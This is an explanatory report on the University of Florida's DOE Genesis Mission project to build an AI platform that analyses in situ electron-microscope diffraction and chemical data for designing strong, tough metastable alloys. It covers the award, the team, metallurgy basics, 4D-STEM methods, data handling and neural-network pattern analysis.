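# The University of Florida's Genesis Mission Project: An Autonomous AI Platform for Discovering Stronger Materials

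## The award, the team and the basic ideas

The University of Florida's Genesis Mission project aims to build an artificial intelligence (AI) platform that interprets electron-microscope experiments on metals and connects the results to physics-based simulations. The platform is meant to help researchers find stronger, tougher and more heat-resistant alloys. The US Department of Energy (DOE) selected the project on 22 July 2026. The University of Florida (UF) leads the work, with researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and the company Thermo Fisher Scientific.

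The University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026) names aerospace, energy and nuclear engineering as the fields that would use the new metals. Doug Spearot, who heads the project, gave the example of a jet engine, which uses fuel more efficiently when it runs hotter but then needs materials that can work at the higher temperature. Experiments on such materials produce terabytes of data, which typically take weeks to analyse and are of little use for designing the next alloy until that is done. The team expects its platform to interpret the data more than 100 times faster, but the platform does not exist yet, and UF has published little about its design beyond the announcement.

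### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, by an executive order of 24 November 2025. According to the Department of Energy (2025), the programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and made the secretary of energy responsible for carrying it out within DOE. It also required the secretary to set up the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system with supercomputers, AI models, scientific datasets and tools for automated experiments. This federal system is separate from the platform that the UF team plans to build. DOE showed the system in a video at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, the day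 it announced the projects, and according to FedScoop (2026) about 278 teams were to gain access to it.

The UF project was selected in the programme's first large competition. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the department reported 278 selections, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The University of Florida and UT Austin, which had five winning projects of its own, both reported more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6% succeeded. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026), the department added 12 larger Phase II awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller Phase I projects, and gave a first-year total of 297.

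The programme's funding is not yet settled. More than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion by July, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But Congress had still not passed the programme's fiscal 2027 budget in late November, when Wilkinson (2026) interviewed its director, Darío Gil, for *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommended capping funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at roughly $468 million. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limited the programme's impact.

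One of the national challenges that the White House published in July, "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality", is directly relevant to the UF work. Under this challenge, DOE is to combine experiments, datasets and physics-informed AI in a loop of prediction, synthesis and measurement. The White House did not name the UF project there, so the connection is inferred from how closely the two descriptions match.

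### The project's title and its budget

The Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026), which covers the projects chosen under the request for applications (RFA), lists the project under Spearot's name. Its official title describes a closed-loop method for designing metastable alloys whose strength and toughness can be predicted, using an "Agentic Multimodal Diffraction-Chemistry Framework".

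A closed loop is a process in which the results of one experiment or simulation help to choose or correct the next. An alloy is metastable when its atoms are not in their lowest-energy arrangement but stay where they are for a useful length of time, because moving them would take heat or force. Strength is the stress a metal can bear before it deforms permanently, and toughness is the energy it absorbs before it breaks. "Multimodal" here means combining different kinds of measurement, namely diffraction patterns (the spots or disks that form when a crystal scatters a beam) and maps of chemical composition. "Agentic" usually describes AI that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as choosing an analysis program, running it and acting on the output. The team has not announced how much the UF software will decide without the person at the microscope.

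The project's title in DOE's list is also narrower than UF's announcement. The announcement refers to structural materials, which are materials that carry load, such as the metal of a turbine blade or a reactor vessel. The title covers only metastable metals, whose properties depend on how a manufacturer heated, cooled and worked them as well as on what they contain.

DOE's list gives no award amounts, and UF did not announce one. Phase I awards in the competition range from $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, so UF's is probably about that size. DOE's selection opens negotiations but does not yet commit the department to pay.

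DOE is also backing several projects on problems similar to the UF team's. A group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also proposes a closed loop for alloy design, by engineering the small atoms that sit in the gaps between the larger ones. At the University of Michigan, Ashley Bucsek leads a project on real-time interpretation of three-dimensional X-ray diffraction from materials under stress, and teams at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are working on structural metals for fusion reactors. Judging by their titles, the UF project differs from the others in combining diffraction with chemical data to predict strength and toughness together.

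### The people and the partners

Spearot, who chairs UF's Department of Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering, is the principal investigator and is responsible to DOE for the work. Ravit Silverstein, an assistant professor in the Department of Materials Science and Engineering and a project lead, runs the experiments that will supply the data. Yijia Gu, also an assistant professor in that department, is the third UF member. The two researchers at UCSB are Daniel Gianola, a professor, and Arda Genc.

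The University of Florida did not assign separate tasks to Gu, Gianola or Genc in its announcement, but the two UCSB researchers, Gianola and Genc, described problems with microscopy. Genc wants electron microscopy to provide scientific insight quickly, whereas it now produces mostly large volumes of complex data. Gianola is concerned that the data arrive too fast for the experimenter to reason about them while the experiment is running. Scientists in that position record everything and find out weeks later whether they captured the interesting moment.

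Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company best known as a supplier to the life sciences, is also a major manufacturer of electron microscopes. UF has not announced what the company will contribute, but a plausible guess is technical access. Software that reads data during an experiment, and perhaps adjusts the experiment in response, has to communicate with the instrument's detectors and controls, which the manufacturer knows best.

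UF named no national laboratory among its Phase I partners. This is a little surprising in a programme built around DOE's laboratories, though universities lead most of the selected projects. The absence may matter later, because the team intends its software for eventual use at DOE user facilities, the federally funded X-ray sources and microscopy centres that admit outside researchers. National laboratories operate most of these facilities. For now, the team can use UF's supercomputer, HiPerGator, and DOE has promised all awardees access to the federal platform, including computing time at its laboratories.

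### Alloys, microstructure and dislocations

An alloy is a metal made of two or more elements. Steel is iron with a little carbon and often other metals, and the alloys in the hottest parts of a jet engine are mostly nickel, with aluminium, chromium and several other elements. An alloy's strength depends on how it is processed as well as on its composition. If a smith heats two identical pieces of carbon steel until they glow, then cools one slowly in the furnace and plunges the other into water, the second becomes several times harder than the first, and brittle, although both still have the same composition.

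The difference is in the microstructure, the arrangement of crystals, particles and defects inside the metal. A solid metal normally consists of many small crystals, called grains, packed together without gaps. The atoms in each grain form a repeating lattice, and the lattices of neighboring grains do not line up where they meet. Many alloys also contain tiny particles of a different composition, called precipitates, scattered through the grains. Heat treatment, rolling and forging change all of these features, so a manufacturer can make metals with very different properties from the same mix of elements.

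The most important defect for strength is the dislocation, which explains why crystals deform at stresses far below a simple theoretical estimate. The estimate assumes that a whole plane of atoms slides over the plane below it all at once. This would take a shear stress of about G/2π, where G is the shear modulus, a measure of the crystal's stiffness. For aluminium, G is about 26 gigapascals, so the estimate is roughly 4 gigapascals. A single crystal of pure aluminium begins to deform at around one megapascal, thousands of times less.

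Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently proposed the solution in 1934. The planes slide gradually, as a defect called a dislocation moves through the crystal. In the simplest case, an extra half-plane of atoms ends partway through the crystal, like a page torn off halfway down a book, and the dislocation is the line along its edge. The bonds around that line are already distorted, so a small force can break one row of them and join the atoms to their next neighbours, which moves the line by one atomic spacing. Once the line has crossed the whole crystal, the upper part has shifted over the lower by one step. The Burgers vector, b, gives the length and direction of that step. Permanent deformation of a metal is mostly the sum of a huge number of these steps.

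Metallurgists strengthen a metal by putting obstacles in the way of dislocations. Foreign atoms distort the lattice, which slows dislocations down. Grain boundaries block them because the slip planes of one grain do not continue into the next, so a metal with smaller grains is usually stronger. In the standard formula, the Hall–Petch relation, the gain in strength is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the grain size. Dislocations also obstruct each other, which is why a paper clip stiffens where it is bent.

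Precipitates show most clearly why the details have to be measured at very small scales. If a dislocation cannot cut through a row of particles, it has to bow out between them until it breaks past, and the shear stress for this is approximately

τ ≈ Gb/L

where L is the gap between particles. In aluminium b is 0.286 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). With gaps of 100 nanometres the formula gives about 74 megapascals, and with gaps of 50 nanometres about 149. Halving a distance far too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve doubles this part of the metal's strength. An electron microscope can measure such distances, and it can also image individual dislocations.

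Strengthening a metal often makes it less tough, however. When a crack opens, dislocations moving near its tip blunt it and absorb energy, and a metal in which they can hardly move may crack like glass. A design method therefore has to predict both strength and toughness, which is the aim stated in the project's title. Heat can also weaken a metal. Its atoms migrate, so large precipitates grow while small ones dissolve, and the gaps between the remaining ones widen. In the aluminium example, a part whose gaps widened from 50 to 100 nanometres would lose half of the strength that the particles gave it. When the metal is hot enough, dislocations can also climb out of their slip planes and get around obstacles, and the part slowly stretches under a steady load, which engineers call creep. Designers working with a metastable alloy need to know how fast such changes happen at working temperature,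 which they cannot learn by measuring the finished part at room temperature.

### From sample to model

UF has announced the components of its platform but not a step-by-step design, so this sequence is partly inferred. Silverstein's group heats or strains a small piece of alloy inside an electron microscope and records the changes as they happen, a method called in situ microscopy. The crystal scatters the electron beam into diffraction patterns, which the team can use to work out its structure, orientation and strain, while other signals show where each element is. The data go to HiPerGator, and AI software turns them into a description of the microstructure, ideally soon enough for the experimenters to use it during the same session. A physics-based model uses that description to compute how the metal should deform or change next. The researchers, or the software, then compare the prediction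 with what the microscope recorded. If the two differ, the team can correct the model or choose a new temperature, load or alloy for the next test.

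## Testing metals inside an electron microscope

The University of Florida describes the data from Silverstein's in situ experiments as diffraction patterns and nanoscale chemical information. It has not announced which alloys the team will test, or at what temperatures and loads. The researchers' earlier papers and equipment give a fair idea of how they would run such an experiment.

### Preparing, heating and straining a sample

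In a transmission electron microscope, the beam passes through the sample, and a detector on the far side records the electrons that come out. Metal scatters electrons so strongly that the sample must be very thin, typically about 100 nanometres.

In *Neural Object Detection for 4D-STEM*, Genc and Silverstein (2025) described how they prepared a sample of a titanium alloy with 80% niobium. They melted the metals together with an electric arc and cooled the melt very fast into foils about 250 micrometres thick. After a heat treatment to even out the composition, they wrapped the alloy in niobium foil, sealed it in a silica capsule with argon and oxygen, and kept it at 800 °C for two hours, until roughly 1% of its atoms were oxygen. They then cut out a thin piece with a focused beam of gallium ions, lowering the accelerating voltage from 30 to 5 kilovolts for the final thinning to limit damage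 to the surface. The finished sample was 170 nanometres thick, about 1,500 times thinner than the original foil.

Experimenters usually heat a sample by attaching it to a chip with a tiny electric heater. *Scanning transmission electron microscopy and in situ heating* describes this method for an alloy of aluminium, magnesium, silicon and copper. The researchers first found a thin region with a crystal axis nearly parallel to the electron beam, then cut it out and moved it to the chip. They wanted to follow individual precipitates as they grew, changed structure and dissolved.

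Straining a sample requires a holder that can pull on it. In *Data-mining of In-Situ TEM Experiments* (2022), researchers stretched thin foils of a cobalt, chromium, iron, manganese and nickel alloy in small steps at 96 kelvin (−177 °C) and filmed the dislocations after each step. Pausing between steps allows time for a detailed scan, which takes much longer than a frame of video.

According to the University of Florida's *Microscopy*, Silverstein's group uses a Themis Z microscope at the university's Nanoscale Research Facility, with a PI 95 holder from the instrument maker Bruker for tensile tests. ME2 Lab's *News from the Group* (2026) reports that the group learned to use the holder in July 2025, a year before the DOE award. In tensile tests with such a holder, a small probe usually pushes on a silicon frame that converts the push into a pull. A load of only 0.34 millinewtons, roughly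 the weight of a grain of rice, would put a stress of 2 gigapascals on a strip 1 micrometre wide and 170 nanometres thick.

### How a diffraction pattern forms

The microscope focuses its beam to a few nanometres and moves it across the metal in a grid of steps. At each step, a camera records a whole diffraction pattern. Microscopists call the method four-dimensional scanning transmission electron microscopy, or 4D-STEM, because the data have two coordinates for the beam's position and two for a pixel's position in the pattern.

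The patterns form because electrons behave as waves. A crystal contains many sets of parallel planes of atoms, and each plane scatters a small part of the wave. The part that scatters from the second plane travels further than the part that scatters from the first. If d is the distance between the planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, the extra distance is d sin θ on the way in and d sin θ on the way out. The two waves reinforce each other when this adds up to a whole number of wavelengths, which gives Bragg's law:

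nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the electrons' wavelength and n is a whole number, usually taken as 1. At other angles the waves from thousands of planes largely cancel, so the camera records bright spots on a dark background.

Scattering angles are very small in an electron microscope. Electrons accelerated through 200 kilovolts have a wavelength of 0.00251 nanometres. *A Geometry-Guided Feature-Space Framework for Interpretable Unsupervised 4D-STEM Analysis* (Genc, Bolden and colleagues, 2026) gives a spacing of 0.239 nanometres for the most widely spaced planes in the main phase of a titanium–niobium alloy. (A phase is a part of the metal with its own crystal structure.) For these planes, Bragg's law gives θ as 0.30 degrees. The scattered beam leaves at twice that angle to the original beam, so its spot would land about a centimetre from the centre of a camera a metre away.

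Each set of planes produces its own spots, and the spots together show the crystal's structure. If the crystal turns about the beam direction, the pattern turns with it. If a load stretches the spacing between planes by 1%, the spots for those planes move 1% closer to the centre. A spot 100 pixels from the centre would move only one pixel, so software has to locate the spots very precisely to calculate strain.

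Making the beam smaller makes the diffraction pattern less sharp. A microscope can focus electrons to less than the width of an atom, but only by bringing them in from a wide cone of directions, which spreads each diffraction spot into a large disk. Genc and Silverstein kept the electrons nearly parallel, with a convergence angle of 0.7 milliradians (0.04 degrees). This produced small, separate disks and a beam 2.6 nanometres wide, still narrow enough to resolve gaps of 50 or 100 nanometres between precipitates.

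### Identifying elements from their X-rays

A diffraction pattern shows how the atoms are arranged, but two regions with different compositions can have almost the same arrangement. X-ray spectroscopy can distinguish them by composition. A beam electron sometimes knocks an inner electron out of an atom. An electron from a higher level then fills the gap, and the atom may release the difference in energy as an X-ray. Because the energy levels depend on the charge of the nucleus, each element emits X-rays at its own set of energies.

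For the strongest of these, the K-alpha line, the physicist Henry Moseley found an approximate rule in 1913:

E ≈ 10.2 eV × (Z − 1)²

E is the energy of the X-ray in electronvolts and Z is the atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. The formula gives 1.72 kiloelectronvolts for silicon (Z = 14) and 9.80 for germanium (Z = 32). Genc and Silverstein used lines at 1.739 and 9.874 kiloelectronvolts to measure these two elements in a layered reference sample. From the strengths of the lines, they calculated that the mixed layers contained about 87% silicon and 13% germanium.

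Chemical maps take longer to record than images. Most beam electrons pass through a thin sample without producing an X-ray, and any X-rays produced leave in all directions, so the detector catches only some of them. Slow recording can be a serious handicap when the sample is changing during heating. *Direct electron detection electron energy loss spectroscopy*, a study of precipitation in an aluminium alloy, noted that imaging could usually keep up with the changes while chemical methods struggled. The study used a faster detector to measure the energy that beam electrons lose in the sample, which also depends on the elements present.

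That alternative might also suit the UF team, because several of its alloys rely on about 1% oxygen. Oxygen emits X-rays at 0.525 kiloelectronvolts, close to a titanium line at 0.452, so a small oxygen signal is hard to separate from a large titanium one.

UF's description of the data fits both 4D-STEM and X-ray spectroscopy, though its announcement does not name either. The paper by Genc and colleagues, which Silverstein and Gianola co-wrote and which credits the Genesis Mission award, is much stronger evidence that the project uses them. It is entirely about analysing 4D-STEM data, with X-ray spectroscopy used in a smaller role to check the composition of the silicon–germanium sample. 4D-STEM is therefore very probably the platform's main measurement, and X-ray spectroscopy is the most likely source of the chemical data. However, the researchers did not heat or strain their samples during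 these scans, so the paper does not yet demonstrate the in situ part of the project.

The equipment used in the paper also suggests what Thermo Fisher could contribute. The researchers thinned the titanium–niobium alloy with a Thermo Fisher ion-beam instrument and scanned it with the company's Spectra 200 microscope and Ceta S camera. The Themis Z at UF comes from FEI, which Thermo Fisher bought in 2016.

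### The team's in situ experiments

Silverstein and Gianola have already tested a metal of the kind named in the project's title. *Interstitial-mediated spinodal decomposition pathways leading to strengthening in TiNb* (Silverstein, Mignerot and colleagues, 2025) describes an alloy of equal parts titanium and niobium, with oxygen atoms in the gaps between the metal atoms. Niobium is a refractory metal, meaning it melts at a very high temperature. Many refractory alloys stay strong when hot but are brittle at room temperature, much like ceramics.

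The oxygen made the alloy separate into regions of different composition. Some regions developed gentle ripples in composition, a few nanometres to tens of nanometres across. These formed by spinodal decomposition, in which a uniform mixture separates gradually everywhere at once. Other regions formed thin alternating plates of two phases. The researchers pulled tiny samples apart inside an electron microscope to see how each region deformed. Dislocations moved with difficulty through the rippled regions but easily through the niobium-rich plates, which helped the metal deform more evenly.

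The alloy withstood more than 2 gigapascals in tension, about twice the strength of the most common titanium alloy in aircraft, and kept a moderate resistance to the start of a crack. *Multiphase Design Strategies in Nb–Ti Refractory Alloys with Interstitial Alloying*, a conference abstract by Silverstein, Della Ventura and colleagues (2025), gives a higher figure of up to 3 gigapascals. Both figures come from very small samples, which are often stronger than large pieces of the same metal because they contain fewer flaws, so neither can be taken as the strength of a finished part. The explanation of how the alloy deforms is probably the more useful result for the UF platform, since a model of strength has to reproduce that behavior.

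In a related project, *Improved Mechanical Behavior in Metastable Ti–50Nb via Oxygen-Induced Phase Evolution*, Purstl, Silverstein and colleagues studied how heat and stress change the crystal structure of a half-niobium alloy with 1% oxygen. They recorded scanned diffraction patterns while the sample was under strain, and also compressed tiny samples in an X-ray beam.

In *Defect-assisted refinement of nanoscale alpha in titanium alloys*, other researchers used 4D-STEM to watch nanoscale particles precipitate between much larger plates in a titanium alloy they had deformed at an intermediate temperature. The experiment that the UF platform depends on is therefore feasible, but interpreting such data before the session ends would be new.

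### What high-energy X-rays add

In its announcement, UF mentioned high-energy X-ray techniques as another source of very large datasets, but did not commit the team to using them in the first phase. X-rays obey the same Bragg's law as electrons but pass through far more metal. At 80 kiloelectronvolts, half of the X-rays get through about 1.5 millimetres of iron, which is nearly 9,000 times the thickness of Genc and Silverstein's alloy sample.

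Researchers can use X-ray diffraction to measure the strain in grains deep inside a solid piece of metal as they load or heat it. In nickel alloys at 850 °C, they have tracked the small mismatch between the lattices of the precipitates and the surrounding metal. But X-rays generally cannot pick out single precipitates or dislocations as an electron microscope can. The two methods work best together, because researchers can see how a mechanism operates in the microscope and use X-rays to check whether it also operates in the bulk.

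X-ray beams of this quality mostly come from synchrotrons, which are large accelerators, and several of the main American ones are DOE user facilities. The X-ray work would therefore be a natural way for UF to bring its software into the wider use it has in mind.

### The data and the supercomputer

A 4D-STEM scan produces much more data than an ordinary image because every point holds a whole picture. Suppose the beam stops at 256 by 256 positions, and the camera records a pattern of 256 by 256 pixels at each, with 2 bytes per pixel. The total is

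256 × 256 × 256 × 256 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.6 gigabytes

An ordinary image with one 2-byte value at each position would take up 131 kilobytes. About 116 of the 4D-STEM scans fill a terabyte. With patterns of 512 by 512 pixels, the size Genc and Silverstein recorded, each scan would take up 34 gigabytes and about 29 would fill a terabyte. Genc and Silverstein put the output of a single session at hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, which agrees with UF's description of its experiments.

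How quickly data accumulate depends on the camera. In *Divergent Evolution of Slip Banding in Alloys* (2024), researchers studying deformed metal held the beam at each point for 0.01 seconds. At that speed, the 256-by-256 scan takes 11 minutes and collecting a terabyte takes 21 hours. In a heating experiment, the metal may change during those 11 minutes, and the sample may drift. Faster cameras solve this problem but fill the disks sooner.

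Some detectors produce less data because they record only the pixels that electrons hit instead of full frames. Bansal, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Data-efficient 4D-STEM in SEM*, used one in a scanning electron microscope, a cheaper and more common type of instrument. They scanned ordinary alloys and other materials faster and with less data, and suggested using the same approach for in situ tests.

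UF's supercomputer, HiPerGator, has 504 Nvidia B200 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations, and about 60,000 ordinary processor cores, according to *HiPerGator*, a page by UFIT Research Computing, the university department that runs the machine. Each B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold a terabyte of microscope data. The machine also has 11 petabytes (11,000 terabytes) of fast flash storage for data in active use, and a separate 36-petabyte store.

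UFIT Research Computing's *Facilities* (2026) describes a campus network that carries up to 400 gigabits per second and includes a part for research data, to which the university can connect instruments. At full speed, a terabyte would cross the network in 20 seconds. An actual transfer would take longer because other people use the network and the disks at both ends also limit the speed. UF has not announced whether the microscope will send its data during the experiment or only after each scan is complete.

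Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has already built a system that sends microscope data directly to a supercomputer. The 4D Camera, a detector at its National Center for Electron Microscopy, takes 87,000 frames per second. It produces data at a nominal 480 gigabits per second and generates about 700 gigabytes in 15 seconds. Engineers there connected it to the supercomputers of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) so that the data reach the processors without first being stored as files. In a one-hour test, the system handled more than 10 terabytes, an average of at least 22 gigabits per second. The laboratory also has a web platform, Distiller, that links automated microscopy to the supercomputer. Kuei (2025) noted in *A New Age of Electron Microscopy*, an article for NERSC, that automation lets researchers collect data faster but leaves them with datasets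 that are difficult to move.

At its peak data rate, the Berkeley camera would overload UF's network. But a microscope taking 100 patterns per second of the size in the example would produce only about 0.1 gigabits per second, and 10,000 patterns per second would produce about 10 gigabits per second. Data transfer is therefore unlikely to delay the UF team unless it uses an exceptionally fast camera. A single scan may not need a supercomputer, since Genc and colleagues analysed theirs on a desktop computer. HiPerGator is more likely to be useful for long series of scans and for running simulations alongside them.

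### The limits of a thin sample

A metal may behave differently in a thin foil than in a large part. In a sample 170 nanometres thick, no dislocation is more than 85 nanometres from a surface, where it can escape from the crystal and stop obstructing other dislocations. Atoms also move easily along surfaces, and new particles can form there. When researchers heated an iron alloy with 15% silicon in a microscope, they found particles of another iron phase both on the surface and inside the foil. In a thick piece of the same alloy, the atoms instead change from one ordered arrangement to another at 650 °C. A model trained only on the foil would therefore predict the wrong change for the thick piece.

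Thin samples also bend, which can produce false strain readings. In a silicon–germanium sample, Genc and Silverstein measured false strains of 0.1 to 0.2% in a direction that should have had no strain, while the real strain they were looking for was about 0.8%. An error of that size would matter a lot in an alloy with smaller strains.

The beam can alter the sample too. In a head-on collision, an electron accelerated through 200 kilovolts can transfer at most about 11 electronvolts to a titanium atom, 19 to an aluminium atom and 33 to an oxygen atom. Knocking a metal atom permanently out of place takes very roughly 15 to 20 electronvolts, so titanium is fairly safe at this voltage, but aluminium can be damaged. The oxygen in the team's alloys may be more vulnerable because it is light and sits in gaps in the lattice. Experimenters can check for this damage by heating a second area with the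 beam off and comparing the two areas afterwards.

The small scan area is the hardest limit to get around. The researchers who studied slip banding moved their beam in steps of 1.5 nanometres. At that spacing, a 256-by-256 scan covers a square 384 nanometres across. In a foil 170 nanometres thick, it samples about 0.025 cubic micrometres of metal, or one 40-billionth of a cubic millimetre. The grains in many engineering alloys are tens of micrometres wide, so the whole scan would fit inside one. The small sample is less of a problem for strength, which depends on obstacles that recur throughout the metal, than for toughness, because cracks often start at rare flaws that a scan this size would almost certainly miss.

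## How AI can read the diffraction and chemical data

The University of Florida (UF) team's data take weeks to analyse, partly because there are so many diffraction patterns. A terabyte holds about 7.6 million of them at 256 by 256 pixels, too many for anyone to look through. Researchers already use software for most of the work, but they have to set it up for each sample, check the output and often run it again. The UF team wants AI to do this work with less waiting and supervision.

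### The conventional analysis

Software begins by finding the diffraction disks. The researcher first records the beam through empty space, which gives an image of one clean disk. The software then slides this image, the template, across each pattern and calculates how well the two match at every position:

C(u) = Σ P(k + u) T(k)

P is the brightness of the pattern, T is the brightness of the template, and the sum runs over the template's pixels k. C is highest when the shift u places the template over a disk. *quantEM* (2026), which describes a new package for analysing electron-microscope data, uses this method and then refines each position to a fraction of a pixel.

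In template matching, the software finds the crystal's orientation by comparing the disks with a library of simulated patterns, one for each possible orientation, and picking the best match. An exhaustive search of 10,000 templates for 65,536 measured patterns takes 655 million comparisons, and each additional phase that the sample might contain needs its own library. The method also depends on accurate settings. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheunert, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program on simulated patterns of a battery material. Moving the centre of the pattern by 5 pixels, or entering a slightly wrong magnification, changed which phase the program chose.

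Strain comes from small shifts in the disks. If a disk lies r₀ pixels from the centre in an unstrained crystal, and the crystal stretches by a fraction ε, the new distance is

r = r₀ / (1 + ε)

A stretch of 0.1% moves a disk 100 pixels from the centre inward by 0.1 pixel, to r = 99.9. Even this small strain matters to an engineer, because in a metal about as stiff as titanium it corresponds to a stress of roughly 110 megapascals.

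One disk shows the strain in only one direction. To get the full strain in the plane of the image, the software needs two disks in different directions. It puts their unstrained positions into the columns of a 2 × 2 matrix G₀ and their measured positions into a matrix G. The deformation of the crystal is then

F = (G₀G⁻¹)ᵀ = RU

where R is a rotation and U is a stretch. Separating the two is called polar decomposition, and the strain is U minus the identity matrix. The result is always relative to the region that the researcher chose as unstrained. If that region was itself under strain, every value on the map is wrong by about the same amount.

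Chemical maps require a separate analysis. An X-ray detector records a spectrum at each position of the beam, and the software compares its peaks with the known energies of the elements. *STEM-Bank-26*, a dataset of 1,499 microscope sessions that *STEM-Bank-26* (2026) describes, contains many of these "spectrum images". To calculate composition, the software subtracts the background, measures the size I of each peak and applies a calibration factor k:

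C_A / C_B = k × I_A / I_B

C_A and C_B are the concentrations of two elements. The main difficulty is that X-rays arrive at random. The count in a peak of N X-rays varies by about √N, so 100 X-rays give an uncertainty of 10%, and reducing it to 1% takes 10,000. A dilute element, such as the oxygen in the team's alloys, produces few X-rays, so researchers have to record for longer or blur the map by averaging neighbouring points.

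Computing probably accounts for only part of the weeks that UF mentions. *A Transformer-based Model for Rapid Microstructure Inference* (Je, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that template matching in py4DSTEM, a widely used Python program, took 5,173 seconds (86 minutes) on ordinary processor cores to find the orientation at 262,144 positions. At that speed, a terabyte of patterns would take about 42 hours. The test covered a single phase and the disks were already located, so a real alloy would take longer. Manual work probably causes much of the delay. Genc and Silverstein described the usual analysis as a series of separate steps that require a lot of manual intervention and adjustment of settings.

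### Finding the disks with a neural network

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input might be the pixels of a diffraction pattern and its output the positions of the disks. For each of many training examples, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network can process a new pattern in one pass, without searching a library.

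Genc and Silverstein adapted the smallest version of YOLOv8, a network for finding objects in images. This version has about 3.5 million weights. Its developers had already trained it on 330,000 everyday photographs, so it needed few examples of diffraction. The researchers marked the disks by hand in 42 patterns from metals and thin films. They then rotated, flipped and brightened these patterns and added noise to them, producing 90 images for training and 12 for checking the results.

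Before looking for disks, the software computes the pattern's autocorrelation, which measures how well the pattern matches shifted copies of itself. The match is good when the shift equals the spacing between disks. The result therefore depends mainly on the spacings and less on each disk's brightness, which varies with the sample's thickness and tilt.

The network divides the image into cells, the finest of which are 8 pixels wide, yet it can locate a disk to a small fraction of a pixel. For a cell near the centre of the disk, it predicts the distances from the middle of the cell to the disk's left and right edges. If these are l and r, measured in cell widths, and c is the cell's number counting from zero at the left, the horizontal position of the centre is

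x = 8 × (c + ½ + (r − l)/2)

A movement of 0.1 pixel changes r − l by only 0.025. To express such small differences, the network assigns a probability to each of 17 whole-number distances and takes their weighted average, which can fall between whole numbers.

The researchers tested the method on their silicon–germanium sample, whose composition implied a maximum strain of 0.85%. They measured about 0.8%. In unstrained silicon, their readings had a standard deviation of 0.05%, equivalent to half the 0.1-pixel shift in the earlier example. A single measurement could therefore just about detect a strain of 0.1%, though averaging many neighbouring points would be more reliable.

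In the titanium–niobium alloy, they found particles about 50 nanometres wide that were stretched by 1% in one direction and compressed by 0.5% in the other. A strain field like this can obstruct dislocations, so a model of strength needs this kind of detail. There was no independent value to check these strains against, so the silicon result is better evidence of accuracy. A desktop computer processed the alloy's 16,384 patterns in 135 seconds, or 121 per second.

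### Sorting patterns without a library

After locating the disks, the software has to work out which patterns come from the same phase. Genc and colleagues did this without a library. They reduced each 65,536-pixel pattern to a few numbers, starting with three distances between disks and one angle. These four numbers describe the shape of the lattice and stay the same when the crystal rotates around the beam.

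To record how far the crystal has turned, the researchers calculated

Ψₙ = (1/N) Σ exp(inφₖ)

for the N disks nearest the centre, where φₖ is the angle of disk k around the centre and i is the square root of −1. Each disk contributes an arrow of length 1. If the pattern has n-fold symmetry, the arrows all point the same way and Ψₙ has a size of 1; otherwise they partly or completely cancel. Turning the crystal by an angle δ turns Ψₙ by nδ, so the same number also gives the orientation. For small hexagonal particles in an alloy of equal parts titanium and niobium, the size was only 0.03 for n = 2 but 0.76 for n = 6, which distinguished the particles from the surrounding metal.

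The software then calculates how different any two patterns are:

d² = d_g² + w_r²d_r² + w_p²d_p²

The three terms are the differences in lattice shape, rotation and position on the sample, and the weights w_r and w_p set how much rotation and position count. A clustering program groups the patterns that lie close together. In the silicon–germanium sample, the program produced 14 fragmented groups and left out about 22% of the points as noise when position had no weight. Giving position a small weight of 0.03 reduced this to five groups, with no points left out.

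In the titanium–niobium alloy, the method separated three phases, two orientations of the main phase and four orientations of another phase, without a list of expected phases. Finding the disks in 10,000 patterns took 150 seconds, and the clustering took about 10 more. This approach suits the UF project because heating or straining a metastable alloy can produce a phase that nobody thought to include in a library.

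Genc and colleagues also clustered the raw pixels and the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. Their own method scored 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the groups separate, compared with −0.46 for the autoencoder and −0.61 for the raw pixels. They trained the autoencoder on only 99 patterns, so a better-trained one might score much higher. Well-separated groups can also be wrong, and an expert still has to decide what each group is. In the silicon–germanium sample, the highest score, 0.89, came from a position weight of 0.3, which mostly smoothed the map and erased real detail.

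### Training on simulated patterns

A network needs many labelled examples to learn to identify a phase directly. Labelling the phase and orientation of a million patterns by hand is impractical, unlike marking the disks in 42, so researchers usually simulate patterns from known crystal structures. This ensures that every label is correct, and they add noise and distortion to make the patterns more realistic. In 2022, researchers trained a network called FCU-Net this way to measure strain in thicker samples.

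The alternative is to label real patterns with existing software, as Wissel, Scheunert and colleagues (2025) did in *STEM Diffraction Pattern Analysis with Deep Learning Networks*. They used template matching to label 40,000 patterns from a battery material and kept the 17,257 with the most reliable results. The networks they trained produced clear maps of the grains, but the predicted orientation could switch back and forth inside a single grain. This happened because the template-matching program could not distinguish some orientations, and the networks learned from its inconsistent labels.

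Je and colleagues used simulated diffraction patterns of copper to train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network processes each pattern as a set of disks, much as a language model processes a sentence as a series of words. Each disk is described by its distance from the centre, its angle and its brightness. The network mapped the crystal orientation at 262,144 positions in 53 seconds on a graphics processor, while template matching took 5,173 seconds, about 98 times as long. Neither time includes finding the disks.

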